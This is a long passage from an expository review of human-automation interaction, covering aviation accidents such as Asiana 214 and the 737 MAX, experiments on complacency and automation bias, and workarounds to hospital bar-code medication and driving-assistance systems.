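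The pilots' main displays showed that the autothrottle had changed to hold mode, but none of the three men in the cockpit noticed. The instructor told investigators that at about 200 feet he saw a speed of 120 knots and thought the autothrottle might not be working. By the time he pushed the thrust levers forward, the autothrottle had been in hold mode for 70 seconds, and it was too late for the aircraft to climb away.

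The crew came close to fixing the problem unintentionally. Pilots at Asiana had an informal practice of turning both flight directors off for a visual approach and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. This crew turned off only one, but if both had been off together, even briefly, the autothrottle would have switched to speed mode and held 137 knots.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause lists four failures by the crew: they mismanaged the descent, unintentionally deactivated automatic speed control, did not monitor the speed adequately, and abandoned the landing too late. Its contributing factors include the complexity of the automation, inadequate descriptions of it in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, poor communication in the cockpit, weaknesses in training and supervision, and fatigue. The pilot believed the autothrottle was always working and would maintain the selected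 speed. Investigators found similar misunderstandings among other Asiana pilots and instructors.

Asiana accepted that its crew had failed to monitor the plane's speed, but argued that the pilots had reasonably expected the autothrottle to maintain it and that Boeing should have designed the autothrottle to do so. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that US and European regulators had already warned Boeing about the problem.

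Asiana 214 is a good example of a going-sour accident, but it only partly fits the three conditions that Woods and Sarter associate with surprises. The pilot's faulty mental model fits best. The condition that the machine acts without a command fits less well, because the autothrottle changed mode when the pilot moved the levers. The danger then arose because the autothrottle was no longer controlling airspeed. Feedback about the autothrottle was weak, but both pilots' displays showed the falling speed, and the runway lights showed that they were too low. The NTSB attributed their poor monitoring to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation.

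The approach also had a problem before the mode change. Boeing's test pilots tried it in a simulator, starting from the same position about five miles out, and could not stabilise it by 500 feet without exceeding Asiana's limits on the rate of descent. A better display of the autothrottle's mode might have prevented the crash, but the crew would still have had to abandon the approach.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

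Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Neither crew could overcome the effects of MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), software that lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Boeing had added it so that the MAX would feel and pitch like the previous 737. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues concentrate on the Lion Air flight, whose pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

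A sensor on the left side of the Lion Air aircraft gave a false reading of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. As the aircraft took off, the reading set off the captain's stick shaker, which shakes the control column to warn of an imminent stall. Other alerts soon showed that the instruments on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed, but the crew had to work out which side was right. The first officer had trouble finding the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which Barshi and colleagues interpret as a likely symptom of stress.

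The crew then raised the flaps, as is normal after take-off. They did not know that this armed MCAS, which began to push the nose down because of the false reading. On a 737, pulling back on the column normally stops the electric motor if it is moving the stabiliser the wrong way. MCAS disables that safeguard because its designers intended it to operate while a pilot was pulling back. Pulling back would therefore stop a faulty autopilot but not MCAS, so a pilot who did not know which system was moving the stabiliser could not predict whether it would help.

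The captain kept the aircraft flying by using a thumb switch to move the stabiliser back after each of 21 MCAS activations. He then handed control to the first officer without ever mentioning what he had been doing. The first officer did not use the switch enough to counter the next activations, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

Here MCAS acted without a command, but the other two conditions need more qualification. The Lion Air pilots didn't know about the system because nobody had told them, so calling their ignorance a gap in their mental model makes it sound like a failure to learn. The Ethiopian crew had supposedly been told about MCAS and had refreshed their training on how to disable it, so ignorance of its existence cannot explain both accidents. The crew had no clear sign that MCAS was operating, but they did have a continuous stall warning and several other alerts, most of them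 produced by the same false reading.

The three conditions also leave out the failed sensor on the Lion Air flight. At Asiana, the equipment worked and the pilots misunderstood it. The Lion Air software followed its design but acted on false data, and the crew were confused before MCAS activated. Their situation was frightening from take-off, so it fits the pattern of a minor event going sour less well than Asiana does. It better illustrates the escalation principle, because the crew had to diagnose an unknown system while the stick shaker warned of a possible stall.

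### How often crews put things right

Accidents like these are a small and unusual sample of automation surprises. In the Dutch survey, 89% of the pilots said they had noticed their latest surprise themselves, and another 5% said a colleague had pointed it out. About nine in ten of the surprises they noticed ended without an undesired aircraft state.

Among 200 of Trippe and Mauro's cases in which the aircraft had been flying with some automation, the pilots took manual control in 45% and used automation to recover in the other 55%. In *Recovery from startle and surprise*, Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2025) surveyed airline pilots about their experience with a method for managing startle and surprise in flight.

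Automation also prevents errors. Trippe and Mauro judge its overall effect on flying to be largely positive, because it has greatly reduced errors caused by fatigue and made navigation more precise. Lists of accidents to which automation contributed, such as Gawron's, cannot be used to compare this benefit with the harm, because they leave out the flights on which automation prevented a crash.

A low accident rate does not show that the automation is well designed, either. Woods and Sarter argue that its flaws cause so little harm because skilled crews, instructors and airlines compensate for them. The Lion Air captain's 21 corrections are an extreme example. If he had landed safely, the flight might have been recorded only as an incident.

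ISHN's *Crew errors caused crash of Asiana Flight 214 in San Francisco* quotes Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman at the time of the Asiana report, as saying that automation has made aviation safer, but that the Flight 214 crew "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted."

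## Why do people rely on automation too much, or too little?

Hart's remark that the Asiana crew over-relied on automation raises the question of how much they should have relied on it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

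In 1997, the human factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley named these mistakes, and most later work has adopted their terms. "Use" is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" is over-reliance, which can make people monitor badly or reach biased decisions. "Disuse" is under-reliance, or neglecting automation that could help. "Abuse" is when designers and managers automate tasks without enough regard for the effect on people's performance. The operator's job then consists of whatever tasks the automation leaves over, as in the plants Bainbridge described. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

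Parasuraman and Riley blame much disuse on false alarms, which often occur because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is. Suppose a warning system makes a million checks, and a fault is present in 100 of them. If the system detects 99% of faults and gives a false alarm in 1% of fault-free checks, it will catch 99 faults but also give 9,999 false alarms. About 99 out of every 100 alarms will be false, and operators may stop hurrying to answer them.

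*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) defines disuse, or under-reliance, by comparison with a rational decision maker who weighs gains and losses. By that standard, an operator who ignores a nearly worthless alarm is not under-relying on it. A bad outcome does not prove over-reliance either, because someone can rely sensibly on a good machine and be unlucky.

### Complacency and automation bias

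Researchers have mostly studied over-reliance under two headings, complacency and automation bias. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than some standard requires. Automation bias means letting a machine's advice or silence replace one's own search for information.

Over-reliance can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine doesn't warn of it, as when a writer leaves "form" in a sentence that needs "from" because the spelling checker did not underline it. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice from the machine, such as by letting the checker change an unusual surname that was spelled correctly.

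Researchers disagree about what causes each error. Linda Skitka, a psychologist who ran some of the main experiments, attributes both errors to automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. The cause can't be identified from an error of omission alone, because the person may have stopped looking at the gauges, or may have glanced at them and taken the lack of a warning to mean that all was well.

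### Forty people and a steady machine

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experiments to show that complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

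After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. But when monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. So the failures were easy enough to see, but people missed them when they also had to steer and manage fuel. This differs from the vigilance problem Bainbridge described, in which people lose attention because very little is happening.

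### Students with an imperfect aid

People also miss things without automation, so an experiment on automation bias needs a group that does the same task unaided. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports this comparison. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives fuller figures.

Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to track a moving target. They also had to press buttons when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or when gauges entered a red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right. There were 100 events over eight trials of about eight minutes each. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on another six.

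| What the aid did | Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave correct instructions | 88 | 83.03 correct responses | 71.85 correct responses |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
| Gave wrong instructions | 6 | 3.92 instructions followed | Not applicable |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 correct responses | 83.68 correct responses |

(On the six silent events, Skitka counted any response, right or wrong, as noticing. That is partly why the unaided students look so much better on these than on ordinary events.)

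Only one student with the aid followed none of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Over all 100 events, the aid still helped, because it increased correct responses by about 11 when it was right and reduced them by about six when it was silent or wrong. Students without the aid outperformed those with it, according to the abstract of the 1999 article, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed. If students relied on the aid equally, however reliable it was, it would stop helping overall once it failed on about one event in five. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but in a real cockpit a single missed warning could matter more than all the other errors combined.

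The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they believed that it announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94% for both. Students who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors of both kinds. (Skitka states the opposite in her text, but the correlations in her table point this way.) Students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors, with a correlation of 0.66 for errors of commission. But the students answered these questions afterwards, so they may have been describing what they had done rather than why.

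Alberdi (2009) argues that the word "over-reliance" can mislead people about why someone with computer support misses a problem. It makes training or new procedures look like the obvious remedy, although these do not address every cause. For example, a doctor who overlooks a tumour that the software also overlooked may simply have faced a hard case. Without a comparison with people working unaided, as in Skitka's study, nobody can tell how much the software contributed to the error.

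### Two-person crews and professional pilots

Skitka tested whether a second person would catch what the first one missed, and found that students working in pairs did no better than those working alone. The 144 students, 48 alone and 96 in pairs, did the same task with the aid, which again was silent on six events and wrong on six. On average, they made 1.85 errors of omission and 3.25 of commission.

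A second pilot might still help despite that result. The second student had to do up to 75 multiplication problems as well as help monitor. With 48 crews of each kind, the experiment could also easily have missed a reduction of half an error per crew.

Skitka also tried three ways to make people check. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction had no effect, and neither did telling students that they must verify. Explaining the two kinds of error, and how to avoid them, cut errors of commission from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not reduce errors of omission. This may be because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, while nothing prompts them to check when the system gives no instruction.

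Professionals make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of computerised airliners fly simulated scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Trying to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This resembles Skitka's finding about students who off-loaded responsibility and has the same weakness, since careful pilots may both check more and describe themselves as accountable.

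The pilots were also likely to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. A pilot who follows a false warning may therefore sincerely report that other instruments confirmed it. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys and incident reports, which rely on pilots' memories.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias. They concluded that both affect experts as well as novices, that practice alone does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. An explanation can still reduce the errors it causes. Skitka's cut errors of commission by about a third, although the students who heard it still followed more than two of the six wrong instructions.

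### Trust and self-confidence

Lee and See conclude in their review that trust in a machine guides how much people rely on it but does not completely determine it. For example, the students in Skitka's study rated the aid as less reliable than it was, yet still followed most of its wrong instructions.

People also compare the machine with themselves. John Lee tested this in four experiments for his doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, which heats a liquid to kill germs, and could control parts of it by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. Lee compared their choices with their ratings of trust in the controllers and confidence in their own manual control. In a 1994 article with the same title, he and Neville Moray reported that operators generally used automatic control when their trust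 in it exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control otherwise.

Two people who trust a machine equally may therefore use it differently. An expert may switch off a controller that a novice relies on, and both may be right. Either of them will choose wrongly if they misjudge how well the machine performs or how well they could do the task themselves.

An earlier paper, *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992), examined what operators of a simulated plant did before severe accidents. The operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic when disturbances affected their ability to control the plant by hand. They kept manual control even when it led to a catastrophic failure. This may be because people can always believe that their own next correction will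 work.

People may also stop using a good machine after seeing it make a mistake. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students at Cameron University looked at slides of terrain and decided whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer. At first, the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable.

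Telling the students why the aid might err restored some of their trust and made them rely on it more, even when the aid did not deserve that trust. The explanation made the aid's errors seem less alarming but did not show the students which answers were wrong.

These results seem to contradict Skitka's, whose students kept following an aid they knew was imperfect. But Dzindolet's students had a single question to consider per slide, while Skitka's had to track a moving target and watch several instruments. People who distrust an aid need spare attention to act on their distrust. The evidence for over-reliance also covers more kinds of people, including professional pilots as well as students. Real cases such as the paper mills show under-reliance among professionals, but they do not isolate the cause as an experiment can.

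### How people learn not to check

Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. They combined the two in one model, which is structured as a loop.

1. A person starts with some tendency towards complacency. It depends on the machine, including how reliable and consistent it is, and on the person's experience and attitudes to technology.
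2. When other tasks compete for attention, the person gives less of it to the automated task or to the information behind the machine's advice. He may not look at a gauge at all, or may look without taking in that it contradicts the machine.
3. The machine usually works, so nothing bad happens. The person has saved effort at no visible cost, which strengthens the tendency and makes the next check less likely. Parasuraman and Manzey compare this to "learned carelessness", a term from research on safety at work.
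4. Occasionally the machine fails, and the person makes an error of omission or commission. If he finds out, his trust falls and he checks more.

The loop can strengthen every time the machine works, but it is corrected only when somebody notices a failure. The more reliable the machine, the longer people go without a correction. This is close to one of Bainbridge's ironies, because operators of the most reliable machines may be the least watchful when those machines fail.

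The model helps explain the experiments. Repeated changes in an automated system's reliability remind people to check it. Competing tasks matter because they take attention away from the machine. People can also rely too much on an aid they don't trust, because they may be too busy to check it.

But Parasuraman and Manzey built the model from existing studies, so its agreement with those studies is not an independent test. The model also lists influences without giving their strengths, so it can explain why a pilot checked too little but cannot predict how often a particular pilot will check tomorrow. Parasuraman and Riley had already warned that use of automation is hard to predict, because trust, workload and risk interact and people differ so much.

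### When is a check worth making?

Neville Moray objected to how researchers used the word "complacency". A person with several things to watch cannot look at them all at once, so even the best pattern of checking will miss some failures. Missing a failure therefore does not prove that someone checked too little. Before calling an operator complacent, researchers must work out how often the operator should have looked.

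One way to set a standard is to compare costs. A check is worth making if

chance of failure × loss averted > cost of a check.

Suppose an operator can check an automatic controller once an hour. (The numbers here are invented.) Each check takes the operator away from other work worth £1. An uncaught fault costs £2,000, and a check always catches a fault in time. Checking is therefore worthwhile if there is a fault in more than one hour out of 2,000.

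If the true rate is one in 1,800, a check saves £1.11 on average and is only just worth making. An operator who believes the rate is one in 2,200 will expect to save only 91p and reasonably decide not to check. A difference of about a hundredth of a percentage point is enough to reverse the decision.

A wrong decision this close to the threshold costs only 11p an hour, but a larger misjudgement costs more. If the true rate is one in 200, each check saves £10 on average, and an operator who still believes it is one in 2,200 loses £9 an hour by not checking.

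Operators learn this slowly from experience. Even if the machine averages one fault in 200 hours, an operator has a 22% chance of seeing none in 300 hours, compared with 87% if it averages one in 2,200. So 300 hours without a fault is only weak evidence that the machine is as reliable as the operator thinks.

Moray's objection applies most strongly to the 1993 experiment. People there had to steer and manage fuel as well as monitor the system, so checking its display took attention away from the other tasks, and missing some failures may have been a reasonable trade-off for better steering. But this trade-off alone does not easily explain why people missed more failures when the automation's reliability was constant. Some of the people with constant reliability had an automated routine that was always poor, so they had good reason to keep checking it.

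The objection is weaker against Skitka's experiment. Checking took a glance at another part of the same screen, and the students believed that nearly one instruction in five was wrong. By the rule above, a glance was worth making unless the effort outweighed about a fifth of the value of a correct response. If the students had been saving their attention for the joystick, their tracking should have improved, but it was not significantly better than that of students without the aid. However, a wrong response had little consequence for them, since they were taking part for course credit and no aircraft would crash.

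Real operators have far more at stake, but most of the harm from a missed fault may still fall on passengers, patients or the company. Each check, meanwhile, takes the operator's own time and effort immediately. An operator can therefore check less often than everyone else would want, even though the decision is sensible for him.

The cost rule also leaves out the information each check gives the operator about how often the machine fails. An operator who stops checking will learn of a fault only when it does visible damage or someone else finds it, and so can wrongly believe for years that the machine hardly ever fails.

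## How do people change their way of working around a new system?

Operators may give a reliable machine less attention and stop checking it. People also rearrange new equipment, skip steps it requires, and use the added safety or saved time for something else. Researchers call such changes behavioural adaptation when they follow the introduction of a new system and its designers did not intend them.

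### A new monitor for heart surgery

During heart surgery, an anaesthetist watches the patient's blood pressure, heart rate and other signs, and gives powerful drugs to keep them within limits. Cook and Woods (1996), in *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, observed anaesthetists who had just been given a new computerised monitor. They followed 22 heart or chest operations, most of which used a bypass machine to take over from the patient's heart and lungs. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, describe the monitor in more detail, drawing on earlier reports of what appears to be the same study.

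The old equipment was a set of separate devices, each with its own display and controls. The new system put everything on one screen, where anaesthetists could open windows, choose from menus and arrange the data as they liked. But managing the screen was extra work. They might need to call up related readings one after another, and a window opened for one reading could cover another that was about to change. As with "clumsy" cockpit automation, this work was heaviest at the busiest times, when the patient was in trouble.

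The anaesthetists responded by tailoring, which means changing either the new device or one's own way of working so that the two fit. They set up the screen so that each reading was always in the same place, giving up much of the flexibility the designers had provided. Cook and Woods call this system tailoring. The anaesthetists also changed their own routines, which Cook and Woods call task tailoring. They dealt with the menus during quiet periods to avoid having to use them in busy ones, and they kept to a few familiar routes through the menus to avoid getting lost.

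In the first three months, the anaesthetists used only a small part of the menu, possibly because they were still learning. Woods and colleagues reject that explanation for clumsy devices in general, because people build routines around the flaws and keep them. Three months is too short to tell whether that happened here, but the fixed layout at least looks like a lasting choice, since even an anaesthetist who knows the menus perfectly has no time for them in an emergency.

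Tailoring can also fail. Anaesthetists in heart surgery used another new device, a controller that counted the drops of a drug entering the patient's vein and adjusted the flow to a target. They knew it was easy to set up wrongly, but most of the ways they tried to protect themselves did not work. In a series of incidents, the controller delivered a drug when it was supposed to be off. The display gave so little sign of this that the anaesthetists did not suspect the controller when the patient's condition changed. They treated the changes with other drugs, and no patient came to harm.

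When tailoring succeeds, the equipment appears to work smoothly, so designers may never learn that anything was wrong. They may not learn it from failures either. Woods and colleagues cite a study of all the incidents in one medical service over six months. When clumsy computer equipment had contributed to an incident, the hospital rarely mentioned the equipment in its reviews and instead urged the staff involved to find better ways to work around it.

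### Airlines that limit what crews use

Pilots who "escape" from the flight management computer to the panel are tailoring their own work, and airlines do something similar for whole fleets. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they had handled a problem "with a policy", or that their crews did not use certain features. Many of these measures restrict which automated functions crews may use, either in general or in difficult situations. Some airlines taught a set number of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest in service. One manager thought the most important thing to learn was when to switch the automation off. These remarks are paraphrased from conversations, so they are evidence that such limits exist but not of how common they are.

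A limit of this kind leaves crews with fewer modes to confuse, but less practised in the others.

British Airways trained its pilots to avoid a mistake that the design of the Airbus A320 made easy. Early in the airline's use of the aircraft, a crew flew a rate of descent while believing they had set a descent angle, the same confusion that later contributed to the Strasbourg crash. A ground proximity warning sounded and the crew abandoned the landing. Captain C. Seaman, the airline's head of safety, later learned that its training captains had devised their own training to prevent this mistake. Woods and colleagues quote him as saying that the A320 pilots he met were markedly reluctant to admit that the design might have a shortcoming. Seaman objected that the airline was using people's adaptability to make up for a design flaw that was still in the aircraft. The training also covered only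 one pair of modes, so it would not have helped a crew who confused two others.

### Bar codes on a hospital ward

A workaround is a way of doing a job that departs from the prescribed procedure or what the designers intended, usually because the system or procedure fits the work badly. Some of the best evidence comes from bar-coded medication in hospitals.

In *Improving Patient Safety by Identifying Side Effects from Introducing Bar Coding*, Patterson, Cook and Render (2002) studied the bar-code medication system used by the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans. A nurse wheels a cart with a laptop to the bedside and scans the patient's wristband. The computer lists the medicines that are due, and the nurse scans each packet. If the drug, dose, form and time match the order, the computer records the medicine as given at that moment. If not, it displays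 a warning.

One observer watched seven nurses at one hospital for 21 hours before the system arrived and 26 nurses at three hospitals for 60 hours afterwards. Every nurse typed at least one patient's identification number instead of scanning the wristband. Some scanned a spare wristband stapled into the paper records, an identity card, or a wristband lying on the table next to the patient.

The nurses had practical reasons for typing seven digits instead of scanning wristbands. Wristbands did not scan as reliably as medicine packets, and some patients had taken theirs off because of swollen limbs. The nurses all believed that typing was quicker than wheeling a large cart into the room, and they did not like to wake patients. Typing weakened one safety check, but several nurses did it partly to protect another. They said that patients who saw them tended to ask for something, and that they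 wanted to prepare medicines without distraction so that they would notice a wrong order.

Typing a number instead of scanning the patient's wristband still brings up someone's list of medicines, and the computer can still check each packet against that list. But it can no longer check that the list belongs to the person in the bed, which was the purpose of the scan.

The system had also made some tasks harder. In one case, a new patient arrived with chest pain on a ward that was unexpectedly short of staff. A doctor ordered two drugs for immediate use but did not tell the nurse. On a paper chart, a red code on the outside would have signalled the order. The nurse guessed that the drugs would be needed and looked for them in the bar-code system, which did not show orders until a pharmacist had verified them. He found them in a separate ordering system, borrowed one of the drugs from another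 patient's drawer and gave it. He could not record the dose because the drug was not on the bar-code system's list. When he scanned it hours later, the computer recorded the time of the scan as the time of the dose. Correcting it would have taken many confusing steps, so he left it. A nurse on the next shift could have delayed the next dose because of the wrong time.

Orders that did not fit the standard format took longer too. A doctor might want a patient to start on 60 milligrams of prednisone, a steroid, and reduce the dose in steps. Before bar codes, the doctor typed this as a note, and one pharmacist estimated that he could verify it in less than a minute. After bar codes came in, the observer watched a pharmacist take 17 minutes to split one such order into 14 that nurses could scan.

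The software also caused automation surprises. It automatically dropped some intravenous drugs from the list hours after they were due. One was a chemotherapy drug, delayed because the nurses had nowhere to insert the drip. They noticed it had disappeared from the list and eventually gave it, but they told the researchers that a drug could easily be missed this way.

Doctors changed their habits as well. Seven junior doctors in a discussion group all said that they did not routinely look at patients' medication orders in the new system because it took too long. They estimated that they had reviewed each patient's orders about three times a week when they used paper records at another hospital. With the new system, the orders no longer got this regular second check, although nobody had decided to remove it.

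### Fifteen workarounds and a clean record

In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) used observation, interviews, staff meetings and computer logs from five American hospitals to identify 15 kinds of workaround and 31 kinds of cause. The causes included chewed wristbands, torn labels, flat batteries and unreliable wireless connections. The table gives examples from the two studies.

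| What staff did | What encouraged it | What could go wrong unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Typed the patient's number | Wristbands that scanned badly; large carts | The list on the screen belongs to another patient |
| Scanned a copy of the patient's bar code kept on a door frame, cart or belt ring | Missing or damaged wristbands; sleeping patients | The patient in the bed is not the one on the copy |
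| Prepared and scanned several patients' medicines together | A busy medication round | A patient receives medicines meant for someone else |
| Scanned one packet several times to make up a dose | Several packets that looked the same | One packet holds a different drug or strength |
| Left the computer in the corridor | Carts too big for the room or plugged into the wall | The computer warns of the wrong patient, but nobody sees the warning |

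The logs came from four of the hospitals and covered one month. Nurses recorded medicines as given without a confirming scan in 31,772 of 307,698 cases, or 10.3%. They recorded the patient's identity without one in 4.2% of cases. These are not error rates, because a nurse might override the computer when a label was torn, or when the pharmacy had sent two 20-milligram tablets and the scanner would accept only a single 40-milligram tablet.

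Some of the most worrying workarounds also don't show up in the logs. If a nurse scans a copy of the patient's bar code on a door frame, the record looks perfect because the computer cannot detect where the code was. A manager who checks compliance by counting overrides might therefore see an improvement when nurses make more copies.

None of this shows that hospitals were safer without bar codes. Patterson, quoted in *Medication bar codes can work but problems persist*, said that her team generally viewed the system as successful. In a trial that one of its researchers discusses in The Oncology Pharmacist, errors in giving medicines fell significantly with bar codes, though some remained. Koppel and colleagues, however, wrote in 2008 that such reductions had not been clearly demonstrated. The workarounds have also persisted despite experience with the system. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding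 Better Not So Fast* (2021) cites an observational study by Mulac and colleagues from the same year, which found that problems with bar-coded medication were still rampant.

### Taxi drivers with better brakes

Nurses who skip a scan give up a safeguard to save time. People can also keep a safeguard but take more risk elsewhere because it protects them, which researchers call risk compensation. *Improved Safety through Technical Measures?* by Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) is the best-known field study. It examines anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking during hard braking so that the driver can still steer.

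Aschenbrenner and Biehl compared taxis in a Munich fleet that were alike except that only some had anti-lock brakes. The fleet had 747 accidents in three years. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had a slightly higher accident rate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sensors fitted to some of the taxis without the drivers' knowledge recorded extremely hard braking more often in those with anti-lock brakes. Observers who rode as passengers, without telling the drivers they were being studied, noted that drivers with anti-lock brakes took bends more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately and got into more conflicts with other traffic.

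The psychologist Gerald Wilde used the study to support his theory of risk homeostasis. He argued that people accept a certain level of risk and adjust their behaviour to stay near it. On this theory, if a car becomes safer, people will drive it less carefully until the risk returns to that level. Better brakes therefore would not reduce accidents for long unless drivers also started to want less risk.

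The Munich results are good evidence that drivers changed their behaviour, because the sensor data and the observers' reports agree, but weaker evidence that the change cancelled the whole benefit. Even with the accidents split about evenly between two equal groups of taxis, chance alone could have produced a difference of about 15% in either direction, so a real reduction of 5% or 10% could easily have gone unnoticed.

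A much larger set of American data suggests a benefit of about that size. Kahane and Dang (2009), in a study for the US road safety regulator, estimated that anti-lock brakes reduced car crashes overall by 6%. The effect on fatal crashes was close to zero, because an increase in cars running off the road offset the reductions in collisions with pedestrians and crashes on wet roads. Some of the drivers who ran off the road may have been going too fast because they trusted their brakes. Others may have swerved in an emergency and left the road because their wheels had not locked and they could still steer.

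So people do not always compensate fully, even for the device most often cited as evidence that they do. They can compensate only for a change they notice, and they need something to gain by it. A taxi driver feels the brakes work every day and earns more by arriving sooner, but stronger doors give him no such reason to drive differently.

Organisations also use improvements to increase efficiency. Woods and Sarter report that when airlines improve their training, economic pressure leads them to train pilots to the same standard in less time instead of raising the standard.

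### Drivers who get used to supervising

Partial driving automation changes the driver's job to supervision, whereas anti-lock brakes leave it unchanged. The car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. Researchers have to follow drivers for weeks to see how they adapt, because people are likely to be especially careful the first time they use the system.

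*Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (Reagan et al., 2021) reports a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers. Twenty volunteers were lent cars for four weeks. Ten had a car with only adaptive cruise control, and ten had one that could also keep itself in the centre of the lane. By the end of the month, drivers using the lane-centring system were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as they had been at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove without it.

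Ten drivers is a small sample, and taking one's hands off the wheel is not the same as failing to see a hazard. Drivers also choose when to use the system, probably on easier roads, so comparing it with ordinary driving may exaggerate its effect. But road choice does not as easily explain the change over the month, unless the drivers moved to easier roads as the weeks passed.

Cars with partial automation usually remind inattentive drivers to pay attention, and drivers adapt to these reminders too. In a study published in 2024, the institute followed 14 people who drove a Tesla with its Autopilot system for a month. They covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the steering wheel, which stopped the warning. After the first week, 64% fewer warnings escalated to a more insistent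 stage.

Despite that fall, the drivers became more likely to look away or do other things around the time of a warning, and the longer they used Autopilot, the sooner they became distracted again once the warning stopped. They had learned how little the car required of them, so the fall was not a sign that they were paying more attention. Like the nurses who copied bar codes, they satisfied the machine's test without doing what the test was meant to ensure.

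### Why the changes differ from place to place

The same device can lead to different changes because people fit it to their own work. In Patterson and colleagues' study, nurses typed patients' numbers at all three hospitals, but scanned several patients' medicines in advance at only two. Each substitute for a worn wristband appeared at only one hospital. Some of this variation may be due to chance, because the observer spent only three hours at the smallest hospital and 33 on the acute wards of the largest.

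Hospitals' preparations for computer failure are a clearer example. All of them needed to know which medicines to give if the power went off. Some kept full paper records alongside the computer, some printed the records every few hours, and some copied a summary every hour to computers with emergency power. One plan was to return to paper within 15 minutes of a power cut. These choices affected nurses' daily work, because scanning saved no time for a nurse who also had to write everything down.

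What managers can measure also affects how people work. The bar-code system required nurses to type an explanation when a medicine was late, and nurses at every hospital became anxious when they had to do this. Several worried that managers could now easily compare individual nurses' punctuality. Before the system was in use, the observer had seen a nurse interrupt a medication round to fix the restraints of a patient at risk of falling. One nurse thought her colleagues would now be more likely to put off tasks like that. Patterson and colleagues expected the pressure to be on time to grow in hospitals that rewarded punctuality or punished lateness, and to fade in those that made clear that preventing falls came first.

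The Munich taxi company provides some evidence that incentives have this effect. In the year after the main study, it made drivers pay part of the cost of repairs and threatened to dismiss those with the worst records. The accident rate fell sharply in taxis both with and without anti-lock brakes. Other things may have changed that year, but the drivers could evidently be more careful than they had been.

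Workload and local knowledge also vary. An anaesthetist who expects a crisis when the patient comes off the bypass machine can prepare the screen beforehand, but a ward nurse cannot know when a patient with chest pain will arrive. Rules also cannot allow for everything that people on the spot can see. Naikar and Elix (2016), in *Integrated System Design*, describe an American fire department whose procedures forbid crews to attack a fire from opposite sides, because one crew can push it towards the other, but a firefighter described a fire where this was the main tactic. The department accepts such departures if they serve its goals and are unlikely to hurt anyone. By contrast, a nurse who gives an urgent drug before the computer lists it may have to leave a false time in the patient's record.

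## What is a joint cognitive system, and how does it explain surprises?

Nurses, anaesthetists and pilots change their routines to suit a new device, and the device limits which routines will work. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist, and David Woods argue that researchers should therefore study people and machines as one unit, which they call a joint cognitive system. This unit pursues goals and adjusts its behaviour to events. On this view, an automation surprise is a breakdown in coordination between people and machines.

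### The computer consultant

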